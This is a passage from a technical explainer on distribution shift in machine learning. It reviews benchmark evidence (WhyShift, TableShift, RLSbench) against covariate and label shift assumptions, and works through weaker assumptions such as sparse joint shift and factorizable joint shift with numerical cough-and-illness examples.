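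González and colleagues discuss the alternative of splitting dated examples into periods and letting the class proportions change naturally. Few researchers do this because suitable datasets are rare and expensive to create, often yield too few test samples for firm conclusions, and sometimes contain only small shifts.

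## Real shifts that fit neither assumption, and weaker assumptions for them

Studies of naturally occurring shifts suggest that the covariate shift assumption is often false for tabular data about people. Few of these studies test label shift directly, so they provide less evidence about it. Several weaker assumptions allow inputs and class probabilities to change together, but some don't determine a unique answer without a few target labels.

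### Five datasets and 169 source-target pairs

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark built from five datasets whose records come from different places or years. Three datasets come from a US census survey, and the other two cover taxi rides and road accidents. The first version of the study compared 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 model configurations. The table shows the seven settings the researchers selected for their main comparison.

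| What the model predicts | Records | Source and target | Main cause of the drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | 1,599,229 | California, then Puerto Rico | p(y\|x), by far |
| Change of address within a year | 620,937 | Mississippi, then Hawaii | p(y\|x), by far |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | 1,506,769 | New York City, then Bogotá | p(y\|x), by far |
| Public health insurance | 1,127,446 | Nebraska, then Louisiana | p(y\|x) |
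| Severe road accident | 297,132 | California, then Oregon | p(y\|x) |
| Public health insurance | 859,632 | New York in 2010, then 2017 | Inputs |
| Income of at least $50,000 | 195,665 | Mostly younger, then mostly older people | Inputs, by far |

The last setting is artificial, because the researchers created it by resampling Californians by age.

They also examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changes in p(y|x) were the main cause in 80% of them, according to the introduction to the first version. In a more detailed count in the same paper, these changes accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%. Changes in p(y|x) were again the most common kind of shift in a 2024 revision.

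These percentages describe only harmful shifts, since the study left out pairs with smaller drops. The pairs are also not independent, because many share a state and a prediction task.

### Dividing a drop in accuracy between inputs and p(y|x)

WhyShift separates the two causes with a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It needs labelled examples from both populations. A change in p(y|x) is only visible for inputs that occur in both, so the method compares the classifier's errors on a shared input distribution:

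s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This distribution gives most weight to inputs that are common in both populations. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal sample sizes, its probability that a source example comes from the target is proportional to the weight that turns p(x) into s(x). The opposite probability does the same for target examples.
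2. Compute the original classifier's weighted error on each set of labelled examples.
3. Attribute the difference between the two weighted errors to p(y|x), and the rest of the drop to the inputs.

The weights have an upper limit, unlike the ratio q(x)/p(x), so a few examples cannot dominate the result.

If a large part of the performance drop is attributed to a change in p(y|x), that rules out covariate shift but not label shift. In the cough example, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an error of 10% on the source data and 50% on the target data under label shift. The method attributes 28.9 of these 40 percentage points, or 72%, to a change in p(y|x), even though the example is pure label shift, which class weights correct completely. The WhyShift percentages are therefore strong evidence against assuming covariate shift for such data, but they don't show how many of the shifts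 were impossible to correct without target labels. Cai and colleagues note that one can run the same calculation with y in place of x, which would measure how much of the drop is due to label shift.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis helps in choosing a remedy. They trained a model to predict employment on census data in which people aged 25 or under were overrepresented, and tested it on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to the change in inputs. Retraining with weights raised target accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, they collected data from all ages instead of reweighting, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

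### Class proportions and the drop in accuracy

A second benchmark study, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), compared 19 methods on 15 two-class tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy. The drop in accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in class proportions, but no clear relation to the size of the change in p(y|x).

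Much of this correlation comes from the four tasks with the largest changes in class proportions, which were predicting pupils' answers at new schools, repayment of home loans, public health insurance and college completion. For well-tuned standard models, accuracy on these tasks fell by 34.5, 22.6, 14.5 and 11.2 percentage points, respectively. On the other eleven tasks, it never fell by more than 6.3 points.

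The two benchmarks' results are compatible, because label shift changes both the class proportions and p(y|x). But changed class proportions do not prove label shift, since covariate shift usually changes them too. Several TableShift tasks split people by a characteristic such as disability status or type of insurance. If the model uses that characteristic as an input, no input occurs in both populations, which makes it impossible to compare p(y|x) between them.

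Gardner and colleagues found that methods designed to withstand changes in class proportions did not close the gap, and often reduced accuracy on both populations. Because the benchmark provides no target data, these methods can only prepare for a range of possible class proportions, so the result does not test the corrections for label shift.

### Unmeasured variables as a cause

In the earlier lung disease example, a change in the number of smokers broke both assumptions when smoking was not recorded. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that such hidden common causes explain many natural shifts. Suppose an unmeasured variable u has different distributions in the source and target. If u affects only the cause, the covariate shift assumption still holds when the inputs cause the class, and the label shift assumption still holds when the class causes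 the inputs. If u affects both the inputs and the class, then p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once. Only p(x, y|u) stays the same, but a correction can't use it directly because u is missing from the data.

Cai and colleagues removed education from census records and trained a model to predict employment using data from West Virginia. The model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Their method attributed much of the drop to a change in p(y|x). Adding education back raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

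Liu and colleagues also found a useful variable that was already missing from their data. Between California and Puerto Rico, p(y|x) changed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. The researchers suspected language was the reason, since these jobs require communication and most Puerto Ricans speak mainly Spanish. Adding each person's ability to speak English, taken from the census survey, cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The same variable didn't significantly improve results when the target was South Dakota instead, so an input that helps with one target may not help with another.

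An imperfect stand-in for the missing variable can also help. Suppose that in the lung disease example, 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have stained fingers, independently of coughing and the disease. Without this input, the risk for a coughing patient rises from 12.8% in the source to 18.2% in the target. With it, the risk for coughing patients with stained fingers rises only from 18.6% to 19.8%. The risk for those without stains still rises from 6.5% to 14.0%, because more of them are smokers in the target. Including finger stains as an input reduces the average change across the target's coughing patients from 5.4 to 2.9 percentage points.

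Reddy and colleagues tested whether extra inputs help on TableShift tasks. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached an average target accuracy of 69.9% using only inputs that researchers had classified as causes of the label, and 77.0% using all available inputs. Source accuracy rose less, from 81.2% to 85.2%, so the gap between source and target accuracy narrowed by about 3 points. These results fit the idea that extra inputs carry information about hidden causes, although inputs can also help simply by predicting the label.

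Their direct measurements are weaker evidence. They report changes in all four distributions on eight datasets, but most of their estimates for p(y|x) are near 2, although this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for a two-class label. Their list of possible hidden causes came from the language model GPT-4o, so it contains suggestions rather than findings.

### Do these results apply to images and text?

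Results from census tables may overstate how often p(y|x) changes in other kinds of data. The WhyShift income task has only nine inputs, which leave out most of what determines a person's income. A photograph often contains nearly everything needed to recognise the object in it, so a hidden variable is less likely to change p(y|x).

A result on satellite images supports this objection. Cai and colleagues studied a network that classifies land use, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They applied their method to the features in the network's next-to-last layer. For an ordinary network, changes in the distribution of these features accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. For a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that make source and target images hard to tell apart, most of the drop came from changes in the class probabilities given the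 features. This network was no more accurate on the target images than the ordinary one. The images were the same in both cases, so whether p(y|x) appears to change depends on which features represent x.

*RLSbench*, by Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), offers broader evidence about images and text from 14 datasets, including product photographs and drawings, tumour slides from different hospitals, online comments and medical records. The differences within each class come from the original data. For example, slides from two hospitals look different even when both show a tumour. Because the class proportions hardly changed in these datasets, the researchers drew new proportions at random, which produced 560 source-target pairs.

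Popular adaptation methods often improved on ordinary source training when the class proportions stayed the same. When the proportions changed severely, nearly all of these methods could do worse than ordinary training. The researchers then added two corrections:

1. During training, balance the classes in the source data, and use the model's own predictions to balance the target data.
2. After training, estimate the target's class proportions with a method for label shift and adjust the outputs by Bayes' rule.

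Together, these often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions changed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. For text, ordinary training on source data followed by the output adjustment alone worked best overall. The adjustment can thus be useful even when p(x|y) has changed somewhat. But the researchers created the new proportions by sampling at random within each class, so the benchmark cannot show how often real changes in images or text resemble label shift. Garg and colleagues give COVID-19 as an example that would not resemble label shift, because treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus itself changed along with the share of positive tests.

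Neither benchmark gives a percentage that applies to a new image or text problem. For tables with few inputs, however, a hidden variable is a plausible explanation from the start.

### Weaker assumptions as limits on the joint weight

For any shift with overlap, weighting the source distribution by w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y) gives the target distribution. Covariate shift assumes this weight depends only on x, and label shift assumes it depends only on y. Weaker assumptions allow it to depend on both in a limited way, and each has its own condition under which unlabelled target inputs determine the weight.

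| Assumption | What the joint weight depends on | When the answer is unique without target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse joint shift | The class and a few unknown inputs | The other inputs distinguish the classes well enough |
| Conditional probability shift | The class and inputs named in advance | The other inputs distinguish the classes at each value of the named ones |
| Generalised label shift | The class, once a representation r(x) replaces x | Only under further conditions on the representation |
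| Factorizable joint shift | A factor for x multiplied by a factor for y | Generally never, unless something more is known about the target |

### Sparse joint shift

Suppose customers start leaving a company more often in some states and less often in others, while customers with the same state and the same decision look as they did before. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* calls this a sparse joint shift. The class and a set I of at most m inputs may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining inputs must satisfy

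q(x_rest | x_I, y) = p(x_rest | x_I, y)

With m = 0 this is label shift. It also covers covariate shifts in which only the distribution of a few inputs changes.

SEES, the method for estimating this shift, can be used without knowing which inputs shifted. It looks for a weight that depends on the class and at most m inputs and makes the weighted source inputs match the target inputs. The version for discrete inputs tries each possible set of inputs. For each set, it compares how often combinations of a few inputs and the classifier's prediction occur in the weighted source and in the target, and it keeps the set with the best match.

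The answer is unique if the remaining inputs distinguish the classes well enough. A rival explanation may involve a different set of m inputs, so the inputs outside both sets must distinguish the classes. In general, this requires more than 2m inputs. If the cough is the only input and one input may shift, the assumption allows every target population, including the common cold.

In a simulation with COVID-19 records, the source and target each contained equal numbers of younger and older people. In the source, 40% of both groups tested positive, while in the target, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did. No single class weight can correct this shift, because positive tests need a weight of 1.25 among younger people and 2 among older people. Classifier accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points from source to target. SEES identified age as the shifted input and estimated a drop of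 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for BBSE and 1.6 for KLIEP.

The paper also reports tests on natural shifts between states and years. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
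| Health insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

These results are more informative than the simulation because nobody designed the shifts to be sparse. But SEES had little or no advantage over BBSE for health insurance, and errors often grew in simulations when more inputs shifted. Under pure label shift, SEES was slightly worse than BBSE, which has fewer quantities to estimate. The natural-shift experiments also measured only how well SEES predicts a change in accuracy, an easier task than producing a better classifier.

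### Naming the shifted inputs in advance

Someone who already suspects which inputs z are involved, such as age, can skip the search. Conditional probability shift lets p(y|z) change but requires the other inputs to have the same distribution in both datasets given z and the class. If z is age, label shift must hold separately at each age. The age distribution can also change, since the target inputs include everyone's age.

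In the cough example, suppose that half of the patients in both populations are old, and that the illness causes the same symptoms at every age. In the target, 32% of young patients and 68% of old patients cough. Applying the confusion-matrix formula to each group gives

(32 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 20% of the young and (68 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 80% of the old

Overall, 50% of patients cough and 50% are ill, as under ordinary label shift. Correcting for ordinary label shift gives every coughing patient an 80% risk of illness, but the correct risk is 50% if the patient is young and 94% if the patient is old.

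With many ages, estimating the share of ill patients separately at each age would be imprecise, so one can let the share vary smoothly with age. The EM procedure then alternates between estimating each unlabeled patient's probability of being ill and regressing those probabilities on age. The answer is unique if, at each age, no class's distribution of the other inputs is a weighted combination of the other classes' distributions. A wrong choice of z still gives an answer, and a good match to the target inputs does not prove that the choice was right.

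### Label shift in a learned representation

Label shift is clearly false when the source contains drawings and the target contains photographs, because a drawn cat never looks exactly like a photographed one. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, instead assume that some representation r(x), such as the outline of the object, satisfies

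q(r(x) | y) = p(r(x) | y)

This generalised label shift does not directly restrict how the original inputs change. Given such a representation, BBSE could estimate the class weights from a classifier based on it.

The representation r(x) has to be learned, and the usual method, domain-adversarial training, fails when class proportions change. It trains a network to give r(x) the same distribution in the source and the target. Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are ill. If the two distributions of r(x) are identical, any classifier based on r(x) predicts illness equally often in both populations. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source predicts illness for 10% of patients in each population, so it misclassifies at least 40% of target patients.

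Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore weight the source examples by class before matching the two distributions, and update the weights using the confusion matrix after each pass through the data. They tested this on the digit datasets MNIST and USPS, keeping only 30% of the source images for half of the digits. Accuracy on the target was 75.7% without adaptation, 83.2% with a domain-adversarial network and 92.5% with the weighted version, which would have reached 94.5% with the true class weights. These figures are the best target accuracies at any point in training, and identifying that point requires target labels.

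Garg and colleagues got much less favourable results in *RLSbench*, where they used accuracy on source data to decide when to stop training. When class proportions changed severely, the weighted domain-adversarial methods often did worse than ordinary training on source data. They got better results by adding their two corrections to existing methods.

Matching the weighted distributions does not guarantee that the right classes match. If cats and dogs are equally common, a network could place target cats where it places source dogs, and vice versa, and the overall distributions would still match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching is enough if each class occupies its own region of the representation and that region is the same in both populations. Confirming this condition requires target labels. A representation that gives every image the same value satisfies the assumption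 but is useless for classification.

### A factor for the input and a factor for the class

Factorizable joint shift requires that

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = a(x) b(y)

for some functions a and b. It becomes covariate shift when b is constant and label shift when a is constant. Such a shift can arise when, for example, a hospital first sees more cases of a disease and then starts receiving more elderly patients, whatever their illness.

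Unlabelled data cannot determine this shift. For any class factors b(y), one can choose

a(x) = q(x) / [p(x) Σₖ b(k) p(k|x)]

and the resulting population has exactly the observed distribution of inputs. In the cough example, the assumption multiplies the source odds of illness by the same number c for every patient:

| Multiplier c | Ill, among those who cough | Ill, among those who do not cough | Ill, among all target patients |
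|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 30.8% | 2.7% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 64% | 10% | 37% |
| 9 (label shift) | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Every row agrees with the observation that half of the target patients cough, and so does every value of c between and beyond them.

The assumption becomes useful when the target's class proportions are known from another source. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* treats this as a separate problem, in which both q(x) and q(y) are known but no record links an input to its label. If a health survey finds that 37% of the target population is ill, even without recording who coughs, then c must be 4, which determines every patient's risk. These risks will still be wrong if the assumption fails. With the common cold, for instance, the odds of illness fall for patients who cough and rise for those who don't, so no single multiplier fits both groups.

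### Random differences between populations

The assumptions so far describe a shift as one systematic change. Two hospitals can also differ in many small ways that nobody can list in full, including local habits, equipment and the wording of questions. One can treat the combined effect of these differences as random and use weights to correct only the systematic part of the shift, such as a difference in age. The random part then adds to the uncertainty of the predictions.

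Suppose that after a correction for age, the risk for coughing patients still varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Using one hospital's risk to predict another's then has a standard error of 7.1 points, even if the first hospital's risk is measured perfectly. Averaging the risks from 25 source hospitals reduces this error to 5.1 points, but adding more patients from the same hospital would not reduce it.

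Estimating the size of the random part requires several source populations that differ from one another much as the target differs from the source. Even then, the data give only the typical size of the deviation. Finding its direction in a particular target requires labels for some of that target's patients.

### What joint weights from target labels can do

With labelled examples from both populations, one can estimate the joint weight directly, without assuming covariate shift or label shift. DetectShift does this to measure the total shift.

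The common cold, which makes more healthy patients cough but leaves the illness unchanged, shows what this makes possible. The correct joint weights are:

| Patients | Share of source | Share of target | Joint weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a cough | 8% | 8% | 1 |
| Ill, without a cough | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Healthy, with a cough | 18% | 42% | 2.33 |
| Healthy, without a cough | 72% | 48% | 0.67 |

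If the target patients are unlabelled, no method can find these weights without assuming something about the cold. A random sample of 100 labelled target patients would contain about 42 healthy people who cough, enough to estimate their weight of 2.33 with a standard error of 0.27. The weight for ill patients without a cough would be much less certain, with a standard error of 0.7, because the sample would contain only about two of them.

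Joint weights are useful when the shift is simpler than the classification problem. If the cough were the only input, they would add nothing, because the 100 labelled target patients already show that about 16% of coughing target patients are ill, and weighting the source reproduces that figure. But suppose each record also contains thirty other symptoms, whose distribution given the cough and the class has not changed. The target sample contains only about ten ill patients, too few to learn how thirty symptoms relate to the illness. The source of 1,000 patients contains 100 ill patients, and the four weights make all of them usable for the target. The effective sample size of the weighted source is about 710. This is again a sparse joint shift, but here the target labels identify the weights directly.

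Target labels can also be more useful from some groups than from others. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. Accuracy improved more when these people came from the group in which p(y|x) had changed most than when they came from the whole population. Finding that group requires already having some target labels. Such a sample also overrepresents the group, so using it to estimate joint weights for the whole population requires correcting for how people were selected.

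Joint weights still need overlap, now for pairs of inputs and labels. In the example where every cat is now labelled "dog", the source contains no cat pictures with that label, and reweighting cannot produce any. A few labelled target pictures would reveal the problem, but fixing it would require relabelling the source or training on target data.
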